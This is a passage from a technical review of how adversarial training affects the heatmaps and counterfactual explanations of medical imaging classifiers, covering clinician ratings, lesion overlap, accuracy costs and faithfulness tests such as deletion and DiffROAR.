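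### Changes that no real scan would show

Real chest X-rays make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, almost all of which are noise. Researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. A small change to an X-ray can stay on the surface, such as a slightly larger heart, or leave it, such as a faint speckle that no patient or scanner would produce. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that robust models have readable gradients because they have become insensitive to changes that leave the surface.

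The link is short to derive. A tiny random change $u$ moves the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the change that points off the surface and $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the same part of the gradient, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f\cdot u)^2} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

Lowering the share of the model's sensitivity that concerns unrealistic changes also lowers the share of the gradient map that is unrealistic speckle.

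It is less obvious why robust training should remove this part in particular, since an attacker's budget allows realistic and unrealistic changes alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the ordinary loss. All training images lie on the surface, so a model needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface contributes nothing to accuracy, so a penalty can remove it without increasing the ordinary loss. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

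Their experiments fit the argument. They hardened networks by several methods, including randomised smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and estimated the surface with a separate network that compresses and reconstructs images. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks first became less sensitive to unrealistic changes, while their sensitivity to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. With still more weight on robustness, they also lost sensitivity to realistic changes, and accuracy fell steeply.

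Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient map with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The comparison is only a proxy for human judgement, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that the most robust model gives the best explanations.

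*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on this account to justify building explanations on adversarially trained networks, but does not provide a new test of it.

### Where the accounts disagree

The explanations make incompatible simplifying assumptions. Lunk and colleagues assume that images can occur anywhere in the space, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that they fill only a thin surface within it. The second assumption surely describes X-rays better. But the sparsity account has the better-controlled experiment, because switching from a per-pixel to an ℓ2 budget removed the effect as predicted.

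They also lead to different expectations about a new diagnostic model.

| Account | Expected map | Effect of more hardening | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Few pixels under a per-pixel budget, no extra sparsity under an ℓ2 budget | Ever sparser | Direct penalties gave unstructured maps |
| Alignment | A likeness of the scan | Closer likeness on average | No correlation for individual photographs |
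| Off-manifold robustness | Realistic structure without speckle | Better, then worse | No proof that training works this way |

No single explanation in the table accounts for all the evidence. ℓ2-trained networks have readable gradients without extra sparsity, so the penalty alone cannot explain why hardened maps look meaningful. The off-manifold account does not explain why a per-pixel budget produces sparse maps. Most likely, several effects operate together, and how much each contributes depends on the budget, the norm and the images.

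None of the three refers to disease, and the metal letter on the cancer ward's X-rays would fit them all. The letter is small and contrasts strongly with its background, so it survives a per-pixel penalty. It is bright, so it shows up in a map that resembles the scan. Srinivas and colleagues define the signal in an image as whatever part depends statistically on the label, and the letter counts as signal because it predicts cancer in the training data. A hardened model could therefore give the letter a crisp, stable-looking highlight with hardly any speckle around it.

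## What specialists saw in the heatmaps of hardened medical models

To find out whether a hardened diagnostic model's heatmaps match disease, researchers have to show the maps to specialists or measure how well they overlap with regions that specialists have marked. Several groups have done this with chest, knee, bone and retinal images, and one group has judged maps of skin lesions by eye. Hardening usually improved the match, but it was often unclear whether the model with the better maps was also the one that diagnosed accurately or withstood the attacks.

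### Skin lesions and the size of the budget

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on 2,400 photographs to tell melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin growth, and tested it on another 897. They then retrained the same network adversarially with ℓ2 budgets between 0.5 and 9. On their 224 by 224 colour images, a budget of 4 lets an attacker who spreads the change evenly alter every colour value by about 2.6 out of 255.

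The standard network's gradient maps looked scattered. As the budget rose to 4, the maps concentrated increasingly on the lesion. In one melanoma, a hardened network's integrated-gradients map highlighted areas of varied colour, a common feature of melanoma. At a budget of 9, noise began to return. Srinivas and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with photographs.

The best budget depended on how the researchers computed the heatmap. Gradient maps looked clearest at budgets of roughly 3 to 5. Occlusion maps localised the lesion well at 4.5 but were incoherent at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Grad-CAM highlighted only the lesion in the network with a budget of 1.5, but also highlighted the surrounding skin in the other hardened networks.

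The quality of the heatmaps also depended on the image. The network with a budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three photographs and a noisy one for a fourth. In another case, the network with a budget of 1 mainly highlighted hairs lying across the skin, and only larger budgets moved the highlight to the lesion. Even the better networks sometimes highlighted hairs or irrelevant dark regions.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggest choosing the budget separately for each image to get the clearest explanation. This would be risky in a clinic. Each budget requires a separately trained network, so the clearest map might come from a different network than the one that made the diagnosis. Choosing maps for their clarity would also hide the cases where the diagnosing network had relied on a hair.

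Even networks that differed only in the random seed that sets the order of the training images gave visibly different heatmaps for the same lesion. Routine retraining could therefore change the explanation a dermatologist sees for an old photograph.

The researchers judged all these maps themselves, by eye, and showed only images that the networks had classified correctly. This shows that hardening can tidy a medical heatmap, but it is little evidence of whether a dermatologist would find the map useful.

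Margeloiu and colleagues froze the early layers of a hardened network and retrained the later ones in the standard way. Retraining the last three of its five groups of layers raised accuracy by 3% over the fully hardened network, though not to the level of the standard one. The maps also became less noisy. Hardening only part of a network may therefore be enough to produce the tidy maps. But the experiment measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs, and the retrained network may have lost much of its resistance to attack.

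### Six radiologists and 300 scans

In a much larger test, Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate the gradient maps of three models. The maps came from 100 images picked at random from each of three datasets: chest X-rays, MRI slices of knees with and without ligament injuries, and small CT images of lung tumours. The radiologists scored the correlation between the pathology and each map's hot spots. A score of 0 meant no correlation, 2 a doubtful moderate one, 3 a definite partial one, and 5 a clear and unambiguous one.

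| Scans | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The standard model's maps were close to useless for all three kinds of scan. Hardening clearly helped, but even the best average score, 2.69, was below "definite partial correlation". The standard deviation of that score was 1.56, so that model produced some very good maps and some poor ones.

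Ordinary adversarial training barely improved the knee maps. They often highlighted fluid in the joint, which can accompany a torn ligament but has many other causes. This mistake is more plausible than highlighting a hair, so it is harder for a doctor to dismiss. With dual batch normalisation, which changes how the network rescales its features, the maps highlighted the injury more directly.

The radiologists used the scale very differently, according to the supplement to Han and colleagues' 2020 preprint. Each radiologist's average score fell between 2.12 and 3.30 for the best X-ray maps and between 0.13 and 1.53 for the standard model's. One radiologist also rated the standard model's knee maps above those from ordinary adversarial training (1.65 versus 1.05), while the other five rated them lower.

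All six readers were co-authors of the paper, and one of them helped devise the study and analyse the results. Hiding which model had produced each map would have been difficult, because the standard maps look like static. The gap between standard and hardened X-ray maps is probably too large and consistent to come from enthusiasm alone. The gap between the two hardened models is smaller and needs confirmation from outside readers. For one radiologist, the X-ray figures for those two models were 2.49 and 2.52.

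Adversarial training also shows the network more varied images, and that alone might have improved the maps. To test this, Han and colleagues trained models on X-rays with random pixel noise. One radiologist rated 100 maps from each model, and the average ratings were 1.14 for weak noise, 1.35 for strong noise and 2.14 for adversarial training, so choosing the perturbation adversarially mattered. How much the random noise helped is less clear, because this comparison included no standard model, and the standard model's 0.57 in the main study came from six readers with very different rating habits.

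### Dual batch normalisation

Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy on Han and colleagues' smaller datasets, and dual batch normalisation was their remedy. Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales each learned feature. During training, it subtracts the feature's average μ over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

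$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

For a new scan, the layer uses values of μ and σ that it stored during training.

Perturbed scans produce different feature values from clean ones, so a single set of averages for both has to be a compromise. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean scans, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 on perturbed ones. A value of 14 is then two standard deviations above the mean for a clean scan but equal to the mean for a perturbed one. Dual batch normalisation uses separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed scans and shares the rest of the network between them.

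1. Take 64 scans with their correct labels.
2. Make a perturbed copy of each scan with ten steps of projected gradient descent, within a per-pixel budget of 0.005.
3. Pass the clean scans through the network with the standard normalisation layers, and compute the loss.
4. Pass the perturbed copies through the same filters with the adversarial normalisation layers, and compute the loss again.
5. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

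The objective is

$$\min_{\theta',\gamma,\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta',\gamma;x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta',\gamma';x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where γ and γ′ stand for the two sets of normalisation parameters and θ′ for the shared weights. The gradient penalty that comes with adversarial training acts on θ′ and γ′, but not on γ. This leaves the standard path freer to use faint evidence.

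The result is close to two models that share filters, and each scan has to go through one path or the other. Han and colleagues attribute the accuracy on ordinary scans to the standard path and the robustness to the adversarial path. When they compared activity in different layers of the network, the pattern of similarity between layers resembled that of a standard model on the standard path and that of an ordinary hardened model on the adversarial path. In the preprint, they also raised the training budget from 0.005 to 0.04 without significantly reducing accuracy, as one would expect if they measured accuracy on a path that never received the perturbed images.

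| Result | Path |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary scans | Standard |
| Resistance to attack | Adversarial |
| Heatmaps that the radiologists rated | Not specified |

The missing entry matters a lot because it would show which path produced the maps. If it was the standard path, the maps describe the accurate model, which may be easy to attack. Maps from the adversarial path would instead describe a robust model whose answers can differ from the diagnosis on the screen. This second possibility is worth checking because the layer comparison shows that the standard path behaves much like a standard model, and the standard model's own maps scored only 0.57.

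A hospital doesn't know which scans have been attacked, so it can't reserve the standard path for clean scans and the adversarial path for attacked ones. It could add a detector, but an attacker could try to fool that too. Sending every scan through the adversarial path would be safer against attack but would probably lose the accuracy that the second set of layers was meant to save. The shared filters may give the standard path some resistance to attack. A buyer would need to see accuracy on clean scans, accuracy under attack and heatmaps, all from the same path.

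### Overlap with the regions that experts mark

Ratings depend on the reader, so other groups have directly measured how well heatmaps locate disease. Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) ran one of the first such tests in *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, including 880 test images on which experts had drawn boxes around the disease. They trained a standard network to recognise 14 findings, then continued training it with half of the images perturbed by the one-step fast gradient sign method, at a perturbation size of 0.005. The heatmaps were class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

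Hardening improved localisation for enlarged hearts, pneumonia and infiltration (hazy areas in the lung). It worsened localisation for nodules, which are small, and made little difference for the other four marked findings. The nodule result is consistent with the worry that hardening discards faint, local evidence, but one type of small finding is not enough to establish a pattern. The experiment did not measure resistance to attack.

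In Khakzar and colleagues' comparison with earlier models, the earlier model with the highest AUROC for classification had the lowest localisation accuracy of all those compared. Classification accuracy therefore cannot be used as a substitute for measuring localisation.

Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, used 33,920 chest X-rays of healthy lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonias. They report that Grad-CAM maps from hardened models stayed more within the lungs, highlighted artefacts outside them less often, and agreed considerably more with radiologists' findings. These results are more encouraging than those of the skin study, where most hardened networks gave uninformative Grad-CAM maps. However, the lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, so a map can stay inside them and still miss the infection.

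For fractures, Najafi and colleagues compared five hardened models with one standard model. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the regions they considered critical in 69 X-rays. The researchers then calculated what share of the marked points fell within the 5% of pixels that each heatmap scored highest. A random map would cover about 5% of the points.

| Model, most robust first | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, gradient | Coverage, integrated gradients | Coverage, DeepLIFT |
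|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 23.2% | 12.2% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 20.6% | 18.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 31.6% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 10.4% | 3.6% | not given |

The most robust model's heatmap covered 31.7% of the marked points, about three times the standard model's 10.4%. The standard model's integrated-gradients map did worse than random placement.

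Coverage did not rise steadily with robustness, though. The fourth most robust model had the best gradient maps, and the second most robust had weak DeepLIFT maps. Among the five hardened models, the rank correlation between attacked accuracy and gradient coverage is only 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. The evidence that more robust models give better explanations therefore comes largely from the gap between the standard model and the hardened ones.

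Differences in architecture may also explain that gap. The standard model is an older residual network, while several of the hardened ones use newer designs, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Hardening normally lowers accuracy on clean images, yet the standard model was four to six points less accurate than the hardened ones on clean X-rays, so it may have been the weakest network in the group. To isolate the effect of hardening, the researchers would need to train the same architecture with and without it.

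The models had also learned their features from everyday photographs. Najafi and colleagues froze those features and trained only the final layer on 9,246 X-rays, so the models were hardened before any of them had seen a fracture. The results suggest that robust features learned from photographs can transfer usefully to bone edges. They are weaker evidence about networks trained adversarially on X-rays from the start.

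The surgeons also viewed the maps for ten images and agreed that the more robust models focused more on the fractures. They thought the occlusion maps best showed a fracture's extent, but the coverage figures do not include occlusion, so there are no numbers to check this judgment against.

### The cost in accuracy

For retinal images, hardening produced better maps but had a major drawback. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) trained a standard and a hardened version of the same 50-layer network to detect moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy. They trained the hardened version with TRADES, which adds to the usual loss a penalty on how much an attacker could change the model's probabilities within an ℓ2 budget.

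On the main test set, hardening lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 78.4%. After the researchers excluded mild cases, about 80% of the images in the whole dataset showed no disease. If the test set had the same mix, a program that called every eye healthy would have scored slightly higher than the hardened model. That program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy images, would have been only 50%, compared with 71.6% for the hardened model and 85.8% for the standard one. On images from another source, the standard model's accuracy stayed at 89.5%, while the hardened model's fell to 66.1%.

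The hardened model's maps matched the lesions better. Boreiko and colleagues scored them by intersection over union, the area shared by the highlighted and marked regions divided by the total area they cover. On 41 images, hardening raised the score from 0.09 to 0.15 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, and from 0.08 to 0.14 for integrated gradients. Tiny lesions make high scores difficult, but 0.15 is still a small overlap.

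Later work from an overlapping group found smaller losses. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), hardening lowered balanced accuracy by six points for retinal photographs and by less than three for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section.

| Images | ℓ2 training budget | Balanced accuracy, standard | Balanced accuracy, hardened |
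|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, Boreiko and colleagues | 0.25 | 85.8% | 71.6% |
| The same models, outside images | 0.25 | 89.5% | 66.5% |
| Retinal photographs, Ilanchezian and colleagues | 0.01 | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| OCT scans, Ilanchezian and colleagues | 0.5 | 95.9% | 93.3% |

The newer retinal photograph model probably improved partly because its perturbation budget was 25 times smaller, but it also had more training images and started from weights already hardened on photographs. The OCT model had the largest budget and lost the least. Most of its diseased scans showed advanced disease, with obvious changes that a small perturbation can't erase, whereas early retinopathy may appear only as a few tiny dots. This rough comparison suggests that hardening does the most harm where the signs of disease are faintest, which are often the cases where doctors most want help.

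More training data can also reduce the drop in performance caused by hardening. Han and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered AUROC on the knee and lung-tumour sets, which had a few thousand images each, but the drop was smaller on a set of 191,027 chest X-rays. They found no significant difference between the standard model and models trained with dual batch normalisation on any of the three datasets.

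For the X-rays, "no significant difference" is weak evidence, because with only 202 test scans and a strict significance threshold of 0.001, the study could easily miss a difference that would worry a hospital. According to the preprint's tables, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for an enlarged heart but fell from 0.86 to 0.79 for pneumonia and from 0.87 to 0.79 for pneumothorax. The model's detection rate for pneumothorax fell from 71% to 57%. Those percentages are close to five and four out of seven, so the test set probably included very few pneumothorax cases.

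The external test was much larger, with 22,433 X-rays from another institution. On these, the dual model performed about as well as the standard one overall, but slightly worse for enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. On the 202 scans, it had appeared to do better than the standard model for enlarged hearts.

### Combining a standard model with a hardened one

Boreiko and colleagues averaged the probabilities predicted by the standard and hardened retinal models to recover the lost accuracy. The combined model seemed to have the strengths of both.

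| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | Lesion overlap, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.09 |
| Hardened | 78.4% | 66.6% | 0.15 |
| Average of the two | 89.7% | 19.4% | 0.15 |

The combined model did not keep the hardened model's robustness. An attack that left the hardened model 66.6% accurate reduced the combined one to 19.4%, barely better than the standard model. This was not a failure by Boreiko and colleagues' own aims, since they wanted better explanations rather than a defence. But it means a hospital cannot infer from clear, lesion-like maps that a model resists attack.

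The figures also suggest that the two halves contribute to different outputs. The combined model's accuracy and vulnerability resemble those of the standard half, while its maps match the lesions as well as those of the hardened half. Simple gradients offer a possible reason. For a two-class model with probability $p$ and score $s$ (the log-odds of disease), the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla s$$

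so a model that is nearly certain adds little to the gradient of the average. Suppose the standard half gives a 95% probability of disease and the hardened half 30%. The average is 62.5%, so the combined model reports disease. But the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 for the standard half and 0.21 for the hardened one. If their score gradients are the same size, the hardened half contributes more than four times as much to the map, even though it favoured the opposite diagnosis.

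Standard models may have larger score gradients, which would offset some of this, and the study's maps were not simple gradients. Still, when the two halves disagree, a doctor should see both answers, not just one map.

### Counterfactual images of the retina

A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive, but not what it would take as evidence of disease there. A counterfactual image shows this more directly, by changing a patient's scan until the model gives a different answer. Starting from a scan $x_0$, Boreiko and colleagues search for

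$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\log p(k\mid x)$$

where $k$ is the diagnosis they want the model to give. They allow changes only within the eye and within the valid range of brightness. The procedure is almost the same as an adversarial attack, and with a standard model the changes had little to do with the disease. With the hardened or combined model, asking for more evidence of retinopathy produced visible exudates (fatty deposits) and haemorrhages. Asking for a healthy eye smoothed the lesions away.

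Changes made under a norm with $p = 1.5$ were sparse and cartoon-like, while $p = 4$ spread them out and made them look more natural. In one image, an artefact near the optic nerve stayed the same when the model moved the diagnosis in either direction, which suggests that the artefact did not influence its answer. This kind of check could expose a shortcut. However, the method sometimes hid lesions behind invented blood vessels. Heatmaps and counterfactuals were also less satisfying for healthy eyes, because the absence of lesions is difficult to highlight.

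Ilanchezian and colleagues made the pictures more realistic by adding a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from a noisy version of the scan and removes the noise step by step. At each step, a classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the chosen diagnosis, while a penalty keeps it close to the original scan. The standard classifier's gradients were often too weak to add visible lesions to a healthy eye. The hardened classifier's gradients worked well, but that classifier was less accurate. The researchers therefore limited the hardened gradient to directions within a set angle of the standard one.

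Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then viewed two real photographs alongside one counterfactual and tried to pick out the counterfactual. They identified the diffusion counterfactual 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists spotted the older method's images 90.4% of the time. The OCT counterfactuals were less convincing, and ophthalmologists identified two thirds of those meant to look healthy. The generator had often filled in the damaged tissue without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

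In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for retinopathy in 20 real and 20 counterfactual photographs. They agreed with the intended diagnosis for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals, which supports the claim that the added and removed lesions were meaningful to specialists. However, the confidence interval was wide, with the odds of a correct answer on counterfactuals ranging from 0.41 to 1.65 times those on real images. The researchers had also chosen counterfactuals that most participants in the first test had mistaken for real, so the result applies to the most realistic images.

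Greater realism makes a counterfactual a less certain explanation. The generator could remove lesions even when the standard classifier guided it, so some of the change came from what the generator had learned about healthy eyes. Boreiko and colleagues had avoided generators because they can hide undesirable behaviour in the classifier. If the classifier relied on a camera artefact, the generator might add a convincing haemorrhage as well, and a doctor would see only the haemorrhage. Realistic counterfactuals may therefore suit teaching and patient education better than checking a model for shortcuts. The generator also failed to produce the large lesions of severe retinopathy, and each image took about 70 seconds, which is too slow for a busy clinic.

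### What the ratings measure

The radiologists' scores, the surgeons' marks and the lesion overlaps all measure localisation, and none of them establishes that the model's answer depended on the highlighted region. In the largest study, the radiologists rated how well a map pointed to the correct pathology but did not first make their own diagnosis, so the study could not test whether seeing the map made their diagnoses better or worse. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine whether the maps make diagnosis more accurate.

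Their scores also do not separate scans the model got right from those it got wrong. A good map beside a wrong answer could help a doctor notice the disease the model missed, or it could make the wrong answer more convincing, and an average rating does not show which.

The way they computed the maps adds a further difficulty. They used the gradient of the loss, which requires a label as well as a scan. They do not specify the label, but researchers normally use the correct one. For a chest X-ray model that reports several diseases, the gradient of the loss is then

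$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla_x s_j$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for disease $j$, $s_j$ is its score, and $y_j$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The diseases on which the model is most wrong get the most weight.

Suppose a patient has both fluid around the lung and a pneumothorax, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20. Ignoring the sign, the fluid gets a weight of 0.05 and the pneumothorax 0.80. The map may then mainly highlight the pneumothorax, which the model failed to report, and a radiologist comparing the map with the known pathology could reasonably give it a high score. A doctor with a new patient could not produce that map, because it requires the correct labels, which the doctor does not yet have.

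## Whether the cleaner map shows what the model uses

Researchers usually test a heatmap's faithfulness by changing the pixels it ranks highly and recording how the model's output changes. These tests often give conflicting results, and they are especially hard to interpret when comparing a hardened model with an unhardened one.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The *deletion* test removes pixels from a scan, from most to least important, and records the probability of the diagnosis after each step. Its score is the average height of the resulting curve. A low score is good, because the probability should fall sharply early on if the top-ranked pixels matter. The *insertion* test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

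In the chest X-ray example, the cancer score fell from 0.94 to 0.93 when the tumour was removed and to 0.15 when the metal letter was removed instead. Suppose removing both lowers it to 0.10. A map that ranks the letter first produces a deletion curve through 0.94, 0.15 and 0.10, with an average height of 0.335. A map that ranks the tumour first produces a curve through 0.94, 0.93 and 0.10, with an average height of 0.725. A lower average is better on the deletion test, so the test correctly favours the map that ranks the letter first.

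The result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven kinds of heatmap on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. It ran deletion with four different replacements and included a random ranking for comparison. The table gives the scores for the random ranking and the two best methods. One of those methods, gradient attention rollout, combines gradients with a transformer's internal attention weights.

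| What replaces a removed patch | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (the model skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the random ranking did almost as well as the best heatmaps. The patches were far darker than anything in a real scan and probably disrupted the model's predictions wherever they fell. When the model skipped the patches instead, the gap between the random ranking and the best maps grew from 0.009 to 0.176. Only transformers can skip patches, though, and most of the hardened medical models described so far are convolutional networks, which need a value for every pixel.

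The ROAD ("remove and debias") test fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours, so the altered image has no hard-edged holes. This disturbs the model less, but the neighbours of a lesion pixel are often lesion too, so the filling may restore some of the evidence.

Another approach is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every training image and train a new model on what remains. Because the new model is trained on such images, a drop in its accuracy means the removed pixels held useful information. In this test, several heatmap methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking. But the result describes the new model, which may use different evidence from the model in the clinic.

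Weight randomisation tests a heatmap by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the model has learned, while keeping the image the same. If the heatmap stays much the same, it cannot be showing what the trained model uses. Plain gradients pass this test, but guided backpropagation and integrated gradients have failed it on images. Boreiko and colleagues used both methods for their retinal overlap scores, so their maps may partly show edges in the photograph. But the scores did change with hardening, so the maps must depend on the weights to some extent. Passing means little by itself, since plain gradients pass but did no better than random in the retraining test.

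### Why the tests treat hardened models differently

Removing pixels perturbs the image, and a hardened model responds to perturbations differently from a standard one. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five network designs, using nine heatmap methods and 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly. The hardened models did better on the deletion test with every group of methods, but the standard models did better on the insertion test.

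The reason appears to be confidence. Their standard 50-layer network gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the hardened version only 0.56. Suppose that both have equally good heatmaps, and that each probability falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are deleted. The deletion scores are then 0.445 and 0.28, and the hardened model scores better because lower is better. If the probabilities rise in a straight line from zero as pixels are inserted, the insertion scores are the same two numbers, but the standard model scores better because higher is better. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores correlated strongly with average confidence.

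Dividing each curve by the model's starting probability would remove this bias. Reporting how far each map beats a random ranking on the same model would also help. Neither correction accounts for differences in how the models react to the holes. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) builds on a finding that models trained with a per-pixel budget are vulnerable when noise or a patch covers a few important pixels. The 101-pixel detector had this weakness after hardening because it depended on a single pixel.

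A steep deletion curve for such a model shows that the pixels highlighted by the map matter to the prediction. It also shows that the model relies heavily on a few pixels, so a wire lying across them could make it miss a finding that a less concentrated model would still catch. A single faithfulness score cannot separate the map's accuracy from the model's fragility.

*EvalAttAI* (2023), which compares attribution maps in robust and non-robust models, reports no consensus on whether the robust models' maps are more faithful.

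Nourelahi and colleagues also found that hardening significantly improved localisation for plain gradients and two other gradient-based methods, but made no significant difference for Grad-CAM-type maps or for methods that alter parts of the image. If hardened models had relied much more on the main object, localisation should have improved for the image-altering methods too. More likely, hardening mostly made the gradient easier to read, and the models kept using evidence from roughly the same parts of the image.

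### DiffROAR

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Gong and colleagues later used it to score their structured maps.

1. Train a model and compute a gradient map for every image.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom-ranked k%.
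3. Train a new model on each copy and measure its accuracy on images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

Both copies have the same number of blank pixels, so much of the damage from masking should cancel out. The score does not use the original model's confidence. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels the map ranks lowest are the more informative ones.

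The standard residual networks scored below zero on two sets of photographs whenever k was under 40%, which means their gradient maps were worse than random at finding useful pixels. Networks trained against ℓ2 or per-pixel attacks scored above zero. On photographs of house numbers, small hardened networks beat standard ones by roughly 10 to 30 points when k was 10%.

Shah and colleagues found that larger budgets raised the score on all four of their datasets, but Gong and colleagues, using a per-pixel budget, found that a tenfold increase removed most of the gain. The best budget evidently depends on the data and the training, so a hospital could not assume that a more heavily hardened model has a more informative map.

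DiffROAR measures how well the highlighted pixels predict the label, which is slightly different from whether the original model used them. If a model relied entirely on the metal letter but the map highlighted only the tumour, a new model could still learn to recognise cancer from the tumour pixels. The map would then score well despite being wrong about the original model.

### Sensitivity to evidence that is not there

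To get around this, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard and hardened models both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block hardly ever changed an answer. Yet the standard models' gradient maps highlighted both that block and the digit, while the hardened models' maps highlighted only the digit.

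Shah and colleagues call the standard models' error *feature leakage*, because the map for one image also marks places where evidence appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard models' maps stopped highlighting the bottom block. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, at least one classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal might appear, including those where it is absent.

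Suppose an image has five pixels. One is +1 for disease or −1 for health, and the others are 0. The simplest detector adds up all five and reports disease if the total is positive. Its gradient is 1 at every pixel, because a signal in any of them would change the answer. The detector is always right on clean images, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.35 can lower a diseased image's total from 1 to −0.75, which makes the detector call it healthy.

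A more robust detector can ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and count only the excess. The same attack lowers the signal pixel to 0.65, which leaves an excess of 0.30, and the other four pixels contribute nothing. The detector still reports disease. Its gradient is 1 at the signal pixel and 0 elsewhere, because small changes to the empty pixels no longer affect the total. In this example, the cleaner map is also a better account of the evidence in that image. Shah and colleagues trained networks on similar images with five possible signal positions, and hardening the networks with a budget of 0.35 had the same effect on their gradient maps.

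Lung nodules can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so leakage is a plausible cause of speckle over healthy tissue in a standard model's map. A radiologist who sees this speckle might wrongly conclude that the model has mistaken healthy lung for disease.

### Leakage in integrated gradients

Hardening does not remove all leakage. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients and measured the total attribution in the meaningless block, which should be zero.

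| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 73.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 83.5% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 87.5% |
| Adversarial, multi-step attack (PGD) | 2.313 | 92.8% |
| Their own penalty | 2.259 | 85.4% |

Multi-step adversarial training reduced leakage by 37%, while one-step training reduced it by only 9%. The gradient penalty made the model more robust but barely reduced leakage, so robustness does not guarantee a clean attribution.

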